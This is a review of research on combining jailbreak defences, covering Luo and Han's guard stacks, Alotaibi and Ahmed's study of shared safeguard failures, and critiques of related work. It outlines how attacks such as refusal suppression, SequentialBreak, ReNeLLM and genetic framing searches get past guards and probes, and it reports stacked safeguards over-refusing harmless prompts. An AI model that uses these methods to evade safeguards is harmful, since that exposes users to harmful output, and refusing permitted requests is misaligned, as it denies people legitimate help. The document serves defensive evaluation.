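Luo and Han sorted 19 attacks into five groups and, as Chouldechova and colleagues advise, gave every attack in a group the same number of tries per goal, from 5 to 80 depending on the group. A goal counted as broken if any try worked. After running the attacks on six undefended models, from Vicuna to Claude Sonnet 4, Luo and Han kept five:

- Adaptive puts the request into a fixed template and adds an optimised string of tokens. Despite its name, it doesn't adjust to the defence.
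- DSN, short for "Don't Say No", adds strings optimised to suppress refusals.
- Refusal suppression forbids the model to answer in the usual style of a refusal.
- SequentialBreak hides the request among others, for example in a bank of exam questions or a game.
- ReNeLLM uses a language model to reword the request and nest it inside another task.

They dropped all the attacks that ask the model to play a lawless character. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, these attacks did worse than sending the harmful request by itself.

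The 15 defences comprise six input guards, six ways of changing the prompt and five output guards, with two tools serving as both input and output guards. Luo and Han first selected for usefulness, measuring how much each defence or combination lowered the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. At each stage, they kept the four best single defences, the four best pairs, and so on. This avoids recommending a combination that ruins the product, but it can discard a defence unusually good at stopping attacks. The safety tests used five attacks and covered 11 defences, leaving out four, including OpenAI's moderation tool.

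Those tests used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are cheap to run and easy to break. HarmBench's classifier labelled the responses. Its labels matched the researchers' on 82% of a sample from undefended models and 90% of a sample from defended ones.

For each attack and model, Luo and Han calculated the percentage by which a defence lowered the success rate. A fall from 100% to 57%, for example, is a reduction of 43%. They then averaged the ten results, giving every attack equal weight.

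### Average reductions and the independence prediction

We can use Luo and Han's averages to compare their combinations with what we would expect if the defences acted independently, a comparison they do not make. PromptGuard alone reduced attack success by 54.0%, and WildGuard applied to prompts reduced it by 79.9%, leaving 46.0% and 20.1% of the original success. If the two acted independently, together they would leave 0.460 × 0.201 = 9.2%, a reduction of 90.8%. The measured reduction for the pair was 86.7%.

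The output guards fell further short of the prediction. All four together left 12.4% of the original attack success, more than four times the predicted 2.7%. But a perplexity filter combined with PromptGuard did better than predicted.

| Combination | Average reductions alone | Predicted from the averages | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard and WildGuard on prompts | 54.0%, 79.9% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
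| Llama Guard and WildGuard on answers | 67.0%, 70.8% | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| All four output guards | 67.0%, 70.8%, 15.8%, 67.2% | 97.3% | 87.6% |
| Perplexity filter and PromptGuard on prompts | 19.2%, 54.0% | 62.8% | 69.6% |

These predictions can mislead because they multiply averages over very different attacks. Suppose there are two equally common attacks and two guards whose misses are independent within each attack. Each guard misses 10% of one attack and 90% of the other, so each misses 50% on average, and multiplying the averages gives a predicted joint miss rate of 25%. If both guards are weak against the same attack, together they miss 1% of one attack and 81% of the other, or 41% on average. If they are weak against different attacks, together they miss 9% of each.

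Engineers who study software reliability worked this out long ago. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, considered two methods of finding faults in a program, each better at finding some faults than others. If a_i and b_i are the chances that the two methods miss fault i, and the misses are independent for any given fault, then

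average of a_i·b_i = (average of a_i) × (average of b_i) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when both methods tend to be weak on the same faults and negative when one is strong where the other is weak. Repeating a method can never do better than the product of the averages, because the covariance is then the variance of a, which cannot be negative. Littlewood and Popov's group saw this as a reason to use different methods rather than repeat one.

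The same formula applies to guards if i stands for a type of attack. The table below shows the share of goals on which each attack succeeded, averaged over Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | PromptGuard | Llama Guard | WildGuard on answers | All four output guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 18% | 1% |
| DSN | 93.5% | 1.5% | 65.5% | 15% | 17% | 5.5% |
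| Refusal suppression | 93% | 93% | 0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 1% |
| SequentialBreak | 100% | 100% | 58% | 97% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 93% | 95% | 95% | 40% | 36.5% | 2.5% |

Llama Guard and WildGuard are good against the first three attacks and poor against SequentialBreak. The perplexity filter and PromptGuard differ more from each other. The filter stops almost all of DSN's strings, which PromptGuard often misses. PromptGuard stops Adaptive and refusal suppression, but the filter is useless against both.

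PromptGuard's results fit its design. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the guard flags explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. Meta reports that it caught 97.5% of attacks in a private benchmark at a 1% false alarm rate. But ReNeLLM's prompts mostly disguise what the user wants, and PromptGuard did not help against them on its own.

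If we multiply the success rates separately for each attack and model and then average the results, the predicted reductions become 82.2% for PromptGuard with WildGuard, 83.6% for Llama Guard with WildGuard, 87.4% for all four output guards and 67.3% for the perplexity filter with PromptGuard. The measured reductions are all at least as large as these predictions. The output guards' shortfall therefore comes from their shared weakness against certain attacks, especially SequentialBreak.

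That weakness matters because an attacker can choose which of the five attacks to use. The four output guards reduce attack success by 87.6% on average, but an attacker who uses SequentialBreak can still succeed on about half the goals.

### What repeated tries hide

The results for output guards closely match these predictions, which suggests that the guards' misses overlap somewhat within an attack. With many tries per goal, independent misses should make the attack's success rate against the combined defences lower than the product of its success rates against each one.

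Luo and Han's appendix allows a more direct check. The adaptive and refusal suppression attacks each use a single version of the prompt, so the appendix gives their success rates per try. Across both models, these attacks produced 4,000 responses, 3,423 of them harmful. Llama Guard missed 59 of those and WildGuard missed 209. If their misses were independent, about 4 harmful responses would have got past both, but 27 did.

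This is good evidence of overlap, although it may not generalise. The 27 responses come from only 11 combinations of goal, attack and model, since the researchers repeated each attack on the same goals. Some of the responses may not be real failures. Luo and Han suspect that some of JailbreakBench's requests no longer break safety policies. If the judge counts a harmless answer to such a request as a successful attack, two guards that rightly allow it appear to fail together. Checking this would require a record of what each defence does with each input, like the one Alotaibi and Ahmed used to measure shared failure.

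Repeated attempts can also hide what a weak guard contributes. PromptGuard alone did not reduce ReNeLLM's success, but when Luo and Han added it to WildGuard, the share of goals on which the attack succeeded fell from 66% to 50%.

For example, a guard might block 30% of an attack's working prompts while the attacker has 80 independent tries. If each try would otherwise succeed 5% of the time, the guard lowers the chance of at least one success from 98% to 94%, which is hard to notice. If another guard has already cut the chance per try to 1%, the same 30% lowers the overall chance from 55% to 43%. A developer who tests each defence alone can therefore discard one that would help in a stack.

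### Why the order of prompt changes matters

Guards that only block can usually run in any order with the same result, but a defence that edits the prompt changes the next defence's input.

Luo and Han tested this with self-reminder, which adds an instruction to behave responsibly, and in-context defence, which adds examples of refusals. On average, self-reminder alone reduced attack success by 18.1% and in-context defence alone by 12.1%, so together they would be expected to reduce it by 28.0% if their effects were independent. The actual reduction was lower than this when the reminder came first (21.9%) and higher when the examples came first (30.5%).

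About two thirds of this difference comes from one result, the Adaptive attack against GPT-3.5, which succeeded on 78% of goals with the reminder first and 22% with the examples first. Across the other nine results, the better order is ahead by an average of only about 3 percentage points.

The Adaptive attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 80.4% of tries with the reminder alone and 86.7% with the examples alone. With both, it succeeded on 37.9% of tries when the reminder came first and 2.9% when the examples came first. If the two defences worked independently, the combined rate would be 75%. On Vicuna, 51% of tries still succeeded with the better order, and with 15 tries per goal the attack succeeded on every goal.

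Luo and Han do not explain why the order matters so much. GPT-3.5 may follow the reminder more reliably when it comes around or after the examples, but testing this would require changing only the reminder's position. The more effective order also reduced usefulness more, lowering the AlpacaEval win rate by 13.9% instead of 9.7%.

### How the costs combine

Combined guards reduce usefulness by less than the sum of their separate reductions. Alone, WildGuard on prompts lowered usefulness by 9.6%, gpt-oss-safeguard (an open guard model from OpenAI) by 6.7%, and PromptGuard by 0.8%. The three together lowered it by 9.9%, less than their sum of 17.1%.

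The output guards followed the same pattern. GuardReasoner alone lowered usefulness by 8.3%, and all four output guards together lowered it by 9.1%. These guards probably block many of the same harmless requests, so adding another lowers usefulness only slightly more.

Each added guard also tends to help less. Checking answers with WildGuard alone reduced attack success by 70.8%. Adding Llama Guard raised the reduction to 83.7%, GuardReasoner raised it to 86.7%, and a fourth guard, YuFeng-XGuard, raised it only to 87.6%. The third guard helped more on prompts, where adding gpt-oss-safeguard to PromptGuard and WildGuard raised the reduction from 86.7% to 94.2%, mainly because it stopped more of ReNeLLM's prompts.

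### The recommended combinations

Luo and Han then combined the best groups from different stages and recommended three systems, one each for developers who care most about security, usefulness or memory. They measured the delay on Llama 3.1 8B with one H100 graphics processor.

| Priority | Defences | Average reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness | Added delay | Size of guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
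| Security | PromptGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts; self-reminder; Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on answers | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds | 43.1 billion parameters |
| Usefulness | PromptGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts; Llama Guard and WildGuard on answers | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds | 35.1 billion |
| Memory | PromptGuard and WildGuard on prompts | 86.7% | −9.6% | none | 7.1 billion |

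The system for saving memory uses only one stage. It adds no delay on average, probably because a blocked request needs no answer.

The most secure combination they tested, which was not among the three, used PromptGuard and WildGuard on prompts, then the reminder and three output guards. It reduced attack success by 98.2% but lowered usefulness by 14.3%, a large loss for an extra 0.8 percentage points of security. With only 100 goals per attack, that extra security could also easily be due to chance.

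Combining stages helps because input and output guards have different weaknesses. A disguise that hides the purpose of a prompt may not hide the harm in the answer. The ReNeLLM attack succeeded on about half the goals when only PromptGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard checked prompts, about 10% when only Llama Guard and WildGuard checked answers, and 4% when all four guards were in place.

The recommended security system also comes close to the independence prediction. Multiplying its three parts' success rates attack by attack gives a predicted reduction of 97.6%, and the measured reduction was 97.4%. Even in its weakest result, ReNeLLM broke only 7% of goals on GPT-3.5.

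The figure for the usefulness system is less reliable. The Adaptive attack succeeded on no goals against the two input guards alone, but on 3% after Luo and Han added the output guards. Adding guards that can only block shouldn't make an attack more successful, and PromptGuard alone had stopped every Adaptive prompt. Refusal suppression shows the same anomaly. If both attacks had stayed at zero, the system's average reduction would be 95.5% instead of 94.6%.

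### Newer models and different goals

Vicuna and GPT-3.5 were long out of date by the time of the study, so Luo and Han repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini and gemini-3.1-flash-lite with reasoning turned off. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the earlier set. They also measured false refusals on XSTest, a collection of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Without the added defences, neither model refused any of these prompts.

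| Model and system | Average reduction in attack success | Goals broken by the most successful attack | Change in usefulness | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, security | 100% | 0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, usefulness | 92.3% | 1% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, memory | 90.4% | 21.5% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, security | 96.3% | 16.5% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
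| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, usefulness | 96.1% | 13% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, memory | 84.8% | 57% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

The combinations transferred well on average, but SequentialBreak still succeeded on 16.5% of goals on gemini-3.1-flash-lite against the full security system, and ReNeLLM succeeded on 57% against the memory system.

The average reduction is also a poor way to compare the systems on GPT-5.4-mini. Of the 1,000 combinations of goal and attack, 3 succeeded against the usefulness system and 44 against the memory system, yet their average reductions across the five attacks are nearly the same, at 92.3% and 90.4%. DSN succeeded on only four goals against the undefended model, so its one success against the usefulness system counts as a reduction of just 75%, which lowers that system's average by 5 percentage points.

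The systems ranked in almost opposite orders on usefulness and false refusals. The memory system refused only 3 of XSTest's 250 prompts but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate most on both models. The security system refused 19 or 20 and hardly changed the win rate. Luo and Han suggest that the reminder may have made some of GPT-5.4-mini's ordinary answers clearer. They also describe many of the refused prompts as extreme borderline cases, such as a request for a fictional character's credit card details. A general assistant could probably tolerate those refusals, but a service whose users often ask about sensitive subjects would need to test the system on their questions.

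### Limits of the selection

Luo and Han chose the five attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. An attack that is mediocre against an undefended model might be the best one against WildGuard. Choosing attacks to beat the tested defences would have made the selection look biased against them, and trying all 19 attacks on every combination would have been impractical. The study covers only requests that a malicious user sends directly in a single message, so it excludes Crescendo's gradual approach and prompt injection through a web page.

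The researchers left out the strongest commercial models partly because attacks rarely worked on them in trial runs. An added defence could therefore lower the success rate only slightly, and a different result on one or two goals could account for most of the measured change. Providers may also apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly send harmful requests, which makes runs hard to compare.

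Finally, Luo and Han chose the best defences at each stage before combining the stages. This approach finds the best overall system only if the stages don't affect one another. They warn that a prompt change could alter how an output guard behaves, and that two defences that look second-rate alone might work best together.

The results include a possible example of one defence weakening others. Self-reminder alone reduced attack success by 18.1%, but adding it to Llama Guard and WildGuard on answers left the reduction unchanged at 83.7%. Multiplying the defences' effects separately for each attack predicts a reduction of 85.5%. On Vicuna, the Adaptive attack succeeded on 10% of goals with the reminder and the two guards, compared with 4% with the guards alone. The six extra goals could be due to chance, but the reminder may also have made the model's harmful answers harder for the guards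 to recognise.

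## Seven safeguards tested for shared failures

Luo and Han's results show that guards can share a weakness against one kind of attack, but not how often two defences miss the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded what happened to every goal in a stack of seven safeguards. No two safeguards' failures were clearly more correlated than the successes of two runs of the same attack on a model without safeguards. However, five of the seven stopped almost nothing in the main attack, so the experiment had little chance of finding shared failures among defences that work, though its results on false refusals are clearer.

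### Three questions about failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three easily confused questions: whether an attacker who writes a new prompt for each of two defences can achieve the same harmful goals against both, whether a single prompt gets past both, and how much gets through when the attacker targets the combined defences.

An attacker might have ten harmful goals and face two defences, a filter that blocks improbable text and a guard model that detects harmful requests in ordinary prose. For every goal, a fluent prompt gets past the filter but not the guard model, and a string of stray tokens gets past the guard model but not the filter. The attacker can then achieve all ten goals against either defence alone, but no prompt gets past both.

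When an attack depends partly on luck, two defences can seem to fail on different goals even though the same prompts would get past both. Suppose a search against the filter finds a working prompt for each of goals 1 to 5, and a search against the guard model finds one for each of goals 6 to 10. The two lists have no goal in common, but each of the ten prompts might get past both defences.

Neither count determines how well the two defences work together. In the first case, an attacker who searches for prompts that are both fluent and innocent-looking might succeed on all ten goals or none. The formula for joint failure applies only to the question about a single prompt.

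### The safeguards and the attack

The stack contains these safeguards:

- A likelihood filter is a perplexity filter that checks the prompt in stretches of 16 tokens, using the protected model's own probabilities.
- A token-anomaly check looks for odd tokens with a simple statistic and uses no model.
- A guard model with 8 billion parameters reads both prompts and answers.
- Two probes check the prompt, one at an early layer of the protected model and one at a middle layer.
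- A refusal-priming prompt adds a system instruction that makes the model more likely to begin with a refusal.
- A perturbation aggregator makes four copies of the prompt and changes 10% of the characters in each. It gets an answer to every copy, checks whether most are refusals, and returns one from the majority.

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filter, the anomaly check and the probes to block about 1% of 805 general instructions. They protected the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 and used the 100 harmful goals in JailbreakBench. Vicuna was the main target because its weak safety training made attacks more likely to succeed, which would give them failures to compare.

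The main attack is a genetic search. It puts sentences from a fixed pool of 30 in front of the harmful request, for example to frame it as something innocent, and keeps the combinations that make a compliant answer most likely. Over 30 generations, it swaps, adds and removes sentences. It also adapts to the defence by ranking any prompt that gets through above any that doesn't. For each safeguard, the search starts from the prompts it found for the undefended model.

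Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard, and gave each search its own random numbers. In an earlier version of the study, searches against safeguards that blocked nothing could share random numbers and repeat each other exactly, so the correlations measured the shared randomness instead of the defences.

### Two controls

Two safeguards can fail on the same goals because some goals are easy for an attacker to achieve. Littlewood and Popov's group described the same kind of covariance for software faults. The correlation can be large. If both safeguards fail on 90% of an easy half of the goals and 10% of a hard half, their failures have a correlation of 0.64 without any other link between them.

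The first control measures how much agreement the attack produces by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search repeatedly against undefended Vicuna and compared which goals it broke in each run. The correlations for the three pairs of runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. The failures of two safeguards would have to correlate more strongly than this before one could attribute the overlap to the safeguards.

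The other control estimates each goal's difficulty with a statistical model:

log-odds of success = α_d + u_i

Here α_d depends on the safeguard d, and u_i on the goal i. The model assumes that u_i is normally distributed with mean zero. For Vicuna, the standard deviation was 2.73, so a goal one standard deviation easier than average has about 15 times the odds of success. The model also assumes that safeguards fail independently for a given goal. It therefore gives the correlation that differences in goal difficulty alone would produce, which we can compare with the measured correlation.

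### Which goals break

The table gives the results on Vicuna for the genetic search and for a second attack, in which a language model rewrites the prompt. The last column covers 100 harmless prompts, each similar in subject to one of the harmful goals.

| Safeguard | Attack success, genetic search | Attack success, rewriting | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
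| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |

Against the genetic search, the guard model made a large difference and the aggregator made a small one. The other five safeguards left the success rate within the margin of error for the undefended model. Each defended search had extra time, so a rate slightly above 74% doesn't mean the safeguard helped the attacker.

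Of the 21 possible pairs of the seven safeguards, five had a correlation above the baseline of 0.620, by at most 0.026. The baseline's three estimates differ by much more than that. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that they can't distinguish any pair's shared failures from the agreement between two runs of the attack.

This conclusion is correct, but it was nearly inevitable for many of the pairs. The five safeguards that stopped almost nothing form ten pairs, and comparing failures within these pairs is nearly the same as comparing two runs against undefended Vicuna. The ten correlations, from 0.582 to 0.646, all fall within the range of the baseline's three estimates. All five pairs above the baseline are among these ten.

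The aggregator's correlations with those five safeguards were lower, from 0.488 to 0.553. This might suggest that it fails on different goals, but its results also varied more between runs. A standard correction for such noise is

corrected correlation = r / √(r_1·r_2)

where r is the correlation between two safeguards, and r_1 and r_2 are the correlations of each with itself in another run. After this correction, the values range from 0.95 to 1.08. Since a real correlation can't exceed 1, the correction isn't precise, but it gives no sign that the aggregator protects a different set of goals.

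The six correlations that involve the guard model range from 0.014 to 0.110, but the guard failed in only 9 of 300 attempts, which limits how large they can be. With failure rates of 3% and 72%, even complete overlap would give a correlation of just 0.11. The guard model and the likelihood filter have a correlation of 0.110, so the goals that broke the guard probably broke the filter as well. A low correlation with a strong defence therefore doesn't show that the defences complement each other.

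The goals' difficulty explains most of the agreement among the 15 pairs without the guard model. Their average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%, when Alotaibi and Ahmed held constant how often attacks succeeded for each goal on the undefended model. Similarly, in the statistical model, difficulty alone would produce a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the measured value. Difficulty's large role also partly reflects how little the safeguards did. If two defences let nearly everything through, their results can have little in common except the goals' difficulty.

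Errors in grading probably don't change the result. The grading model declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second model judged 167 of those to be harmful. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses, mostly ones the grader had trouble with, and found more successful attacks than the grader had. With those labels, the baseline correlation was 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

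### The same prompts for every safeguard

To test whether safeguards fail on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the final prompts from one run of each search, 800 in all, and gave them to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so the model gave exactly the same answers with either one as it did undefended. The two safeguards therefore had a correlation of 1.000 with each other and with the undefended model, which could be mistaken for perfect shared failure.

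The anomaly check blocked 7 of the 800 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786. For 18 of the 21 pairs of safeguards, how closely each one's results match those of the undefended model is enough to predict the pair's correlation to within 0.04. Comparisons of defences therefore need to include the undefended model, because otherwise two defences that do nothing appear to share a blind spot.

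A defence can also block many prompts while adding little protection. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated this test on Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with the undefended model's. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly check blocked only 295 prompts, but its correlation with the undefended model was 0.520, so it stopped more of the attacks that would have worked.

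### What gets through the assembled stack

The genetic search succeeded on 2.3% of goals against all seven safeguards together and 3.0% against the guard model alone. The difference between 7 and 9 successes in 300 attempts is far too small to show that the other six safeguards helped.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested a stack of six safeguards without the guard, and four pairs. They compared each result with an estimate based on the separate tests. The estimate counts a goal as broken only if the search broke it against each safeguard in the combination separately. The six safeguards together let through 57.3% of attacks, compared with an estimate of 47.3%. For the pairs, the estimates were 6.7 to 8.7 percentage points too low. The researchers attribute these gaps to interactions between the safeguards.

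A simpler explanation is that an attack on the assembled stack needs one successful search, whereas the estimate requires a separate search to succeed against every member. Even without safeguards, some searches fail by chance. One search succeeds on 74% of goals against undefended Vicuna, and with the baseline correlation of 0.620, two searches would both succeed on 0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 66.7%. That alone produces a gap of 7.3 points, about as large as the gaps for the pairs. One of those pairs was the likelihood filter and the anomaly check, which blocked almost none of these prompts and so had little opportunity to interact.

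Requiring six searches to succeed lowers the estimate further. If the chance of success varies between goals according to the Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues used, all six searches would succeed on about 56% of goals on undefended Vicuna, 18 points fewer than one search. By this rough calculation, luck could account for the whole 10-point gap. The researchers' advice to attack the assembled stack still holds, because an estimate from separate searches can make the stack look safer than it is.

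None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. All six safeguards together let through 57.3% of attacks, compared with 64.7% for the aggregator, the best single safeguard. This may be a real improvement, although the margins of error overlap.

### False refusals that no safeguard causes alone

The stack's effect on harmless prompts is much larger, and luck in the search can't explain it, because there was no search. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. If the stack only combined these decisions, it would have refused the same 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, and the result was the same in all three runs.

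Before this test, the overlap between the safeguards' false refusals looked like an advantage. If their errors had been independent, the combined refusal rate would have been 81%. The estimate was only 60% because the safeguards often refused the same prompts. Combining the safeguards in practice removed that benefit. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts (99.5%) from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, compared with an estimate of 90%.

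The extra refusals probably come from the two safeguards that change how the model answers. The priming prompt makes refusal more likely, and the aggregator then asks the model to answer four garbled copies. The model might answer a borderline prompt under either change alone but refuse it under both. Removing the guard model hardly helped, since the other six safeguards still refused 82%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes read activations that other safeguards have already altered, but in the order they describe, the probes check the original prompt first.

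The full stack is hard to justify on these results. Adding six safeguards to the guard model stopped 2 more attacks in 300 but raised refusals of these harmless prompts from 26% to 83%. Refusals would be less frequent on ordinary traffic, because both sets contain prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. But people who ask legitimate questions about sensitive subjects would find the system almost unusable.

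### A different attacker changes the ranking

In the second attack, a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its prompt. This attack tried only 24 prompts per goal, while the genetic search tried about 720. Against undefended Vicuna, the second attack succeeded on 22% of attempts, compared with 74% for the genetic search. But it got past the guard model more often, 19% of the time compared with 3%.

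This is probably because the genetic search changes only the sentences around the harmful request, leaving the request itself in the prompt for the guard to detect. The language model can reword the request until it sounds harmless.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard still withstood 81% of these attacks. But undefended Vicuna withstood 78%. The attack succeeded 67 times in 300 without the guard and 58 times with it. This comparison may understate the guard's benefit if the search against the guarded model had a head start, as it did in the genetic attack, but most of the protection seen in the first test was gone.

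The priming prompt changed in the opposite direction. It did nothing against the genetic search, but it cut the rewriting attack's success from 22% to 7%, the best result of the seven. Perhaps the rewriting attack's 24 tries are too few to overcome the model's increased tendency to refuse, while the genetic search's 720 are enough. A test that gave both attacks the same number of tries would be needed to separate the effect of the method from that of the number of tries.

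The result for shared failures stayed the same. Two runs of the rewriting attack against undefended Vicuna had an average correlation of 0.296. Only one of the 15 pairs without the guard model exceeded this, by 0.030. Difficulty accounted for 48% of the agreement, down from 71%.

### A good probe that blocked nothing

The middle-layer probe separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93. At its working threshold, it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful prompts. In the genetic attack, it blocked none of the 300 prompts aimed at it.

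That figure describes only the examples in the test, and an attacker can use other kinds. Adding the framing sentences lowered the probe's score by an average of 66.4 points. The probe blocks only prompts that score above −5.2, and the highest score for any attacked prompt was −10.5. Lowering the threshold enough to catch these prompts would probably block too many harmless ones, since the probe already blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

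The attacker barely needed to adapt to the probe, which blocked only 30 of the 800 prompts in the shared test even though most came from searches that did not account for it. Framing that gets Vicuna to answer also seems to make Vicuna's activations look like those for a harmless prompt.

The early-layer probe distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.64, but it distinguished two collections of harmless prompts from each other with an AUROC of 0.87. It had apparently learned to recognise subject or style more than harm.

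These results are compatible with Anthropic's evidence that a probe and an external classifier make different mistakes, because Anthropic's probe follows the answer as the model writes it, while these two read only the prompt. But the results show that a probe's performance on ordinary examples can be a poor guide to how it will perform under attack.

### A safeguard that seemed to do harm

On Llama 2, the genetic search succeeded in 15% of attempts against the undefended model and 50% against the model with the perturbation aggregator, so the safeguard appeared to make the model more vulnerable to this attack.

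Most of that increase came from better prompts. The search against the aggregator favours prompts that still work after random changes to their characters, and these also worked better on the undefended model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave one run's prompts to both systems, the prompts succeeded 42% of the time without the aggregator and 53% with it. The remaining 11-point difference could be due to chance. With prompts from the search against the undefended model, the two rates were almost equal, at 15% and 17%.

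The aggregator's vote could still do some harm. In a simplified version, three copies each have the same independent chance of getting a harmful answer. If that chance is 30%, the majority is harmful 22% of the time, so the vote helps, but at 70% the majority is harmful 78% of the time. The method relies on small changes breaking the attack, and it can backfire if they disrupt the model's refusals instead.

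On Vicuna, the aggregator reduced attack success when both systems received the same prompts. The rate fell from 76% to 54% on prompts written for the undefended model, and from 74% to 60% on prompts written for the aggregator.

### How much the experiment can show

Llama 2 was meant to confirm the results on a model with stronger safety training, but the attack succeeded too rarely for that. The three estimates of the baseline correlation were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, no pair of safeguards appeared to exceed the baseline, but this changed with the third run. The full stack stopped all 300 attacks, but it also refused every harmless prompt. Llama 2 alone had refused half the matched harmless prompts and 88% of those from OR-Bench.

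Even on Vicuna, the 95% interval around a pair's correlation in a single run typically spanned 0.34, so the study could have missed substantial shared failure. If two defences each miss 20% of attacks, a correlation of 0.2 between their failures would let about 7 attacks in 100 past both, compared with 4 if the failures were independent.

The result also doesn't mean that the safeguards are independent. Their failures were clearly correlated, but the experiment can't show that the safeguards themselves caused this. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected a common cause, because all the safeguards surround the same model, whose refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. Testing that idea would require changing the model's safety training while keeping the safeguards the same.

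The study also covers only single messages and old models, so its correlations shouldn't be used to predict those of a current commercial system. Other kinds of safeguard may show clearer differences. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two language-model judges share far more of their misses than a judge and a layer of fixed rules do.

The dependence on the attacker is better established. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, used a staged attack that succeeded 71% of the time against a pipeline of classifiers that had reduced the success rate of standard attacks to 0%.

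### Can any set of guardrails be complete?

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, from Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

Vassilev considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of such a statement for any n. A program could then search all forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it found a prompt with a valid proof, and output that prompt. The program must contain n, but writing n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for a large enough n the program is shorter than n. This contradicts the proof that every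 program that outputs the prompt is longer than n. Some true statements of this kind therefore have no proof that the checker can verify.

This argument does not establish the conclusion about jailbreaks. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a guard can block a prompt without knowing anything about such programs. A guard that blocks every prompt is finite, yet no prompt can get past it. A convincing theorem would have to require the system to answer harmless requests. Vassilev gives a second version for models that accept prompts of limited length, but it relies on the same kind of statement.

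Every useful system may well have some successful jailbreak, and the record of broken defences supports that view. But we can know that a jailbreak exists without knowing how much work it takes to find. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for constructing one. He recommends constant testing, regular updates and preparations to limit the damage, with the aim of making new jailbreaks take more resources to find than attackers have.

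The effort needed to get past a guard model depends on the best attack available. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a genetic search using about 720 tries per goal got past the guard 9 times in 300, while a language model using 24 tries per goal got past it 58 times. A developer who tested only the genetic search would have greatly overestimated the effort needed.

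## Refusing more and recognising harm better

When Alotaibi and Ahmed added six safeguards to a guard model, the stack stopped 2 more attacks in 300 and refused three times as many harmless prompts. A defence can lower the attack success rate by making a model refuse more prompts of every kind. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this a safety shift in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, and distinguish it from harmfulness discrimination, an improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They think the result of combining defences depends on which effect each defence has. The distinction is useful for judging combinations, but their sorting of defences into the two groups is less convincing.

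### Asking a model whether it would refuse

Long and colleagues worked mainly with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images as well as text. They wanted a finer measure than whether the model refused, so they gave the larger model each request and told it to reply with one digit to comply or another to refuse. They used the probability of the "refuse" digit as the refusal probability. They did this twice, swapping the digits the second time in case the model was biased towards one of them, and averaged the results.

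They tested four kinds of defence on the model itself and left out separate filters:

- Reminders add safety instructions, a written policy or examples of refusals to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.
- Training teaches the model from examples of safe answers. One variant uses a safety-trained model to guide the original model's choice of words.
- Rewriting has the model describe the image or state the purpose of the request before it answers.
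- Noise masks or flips the image, or changes a few words at random.

The table gives one example of each. The distance is larger when the refusal probabilities for harmful and harmless requests overlap less.

| Defence | Average refusal probability, harmful | Average refusal probability, harmless | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
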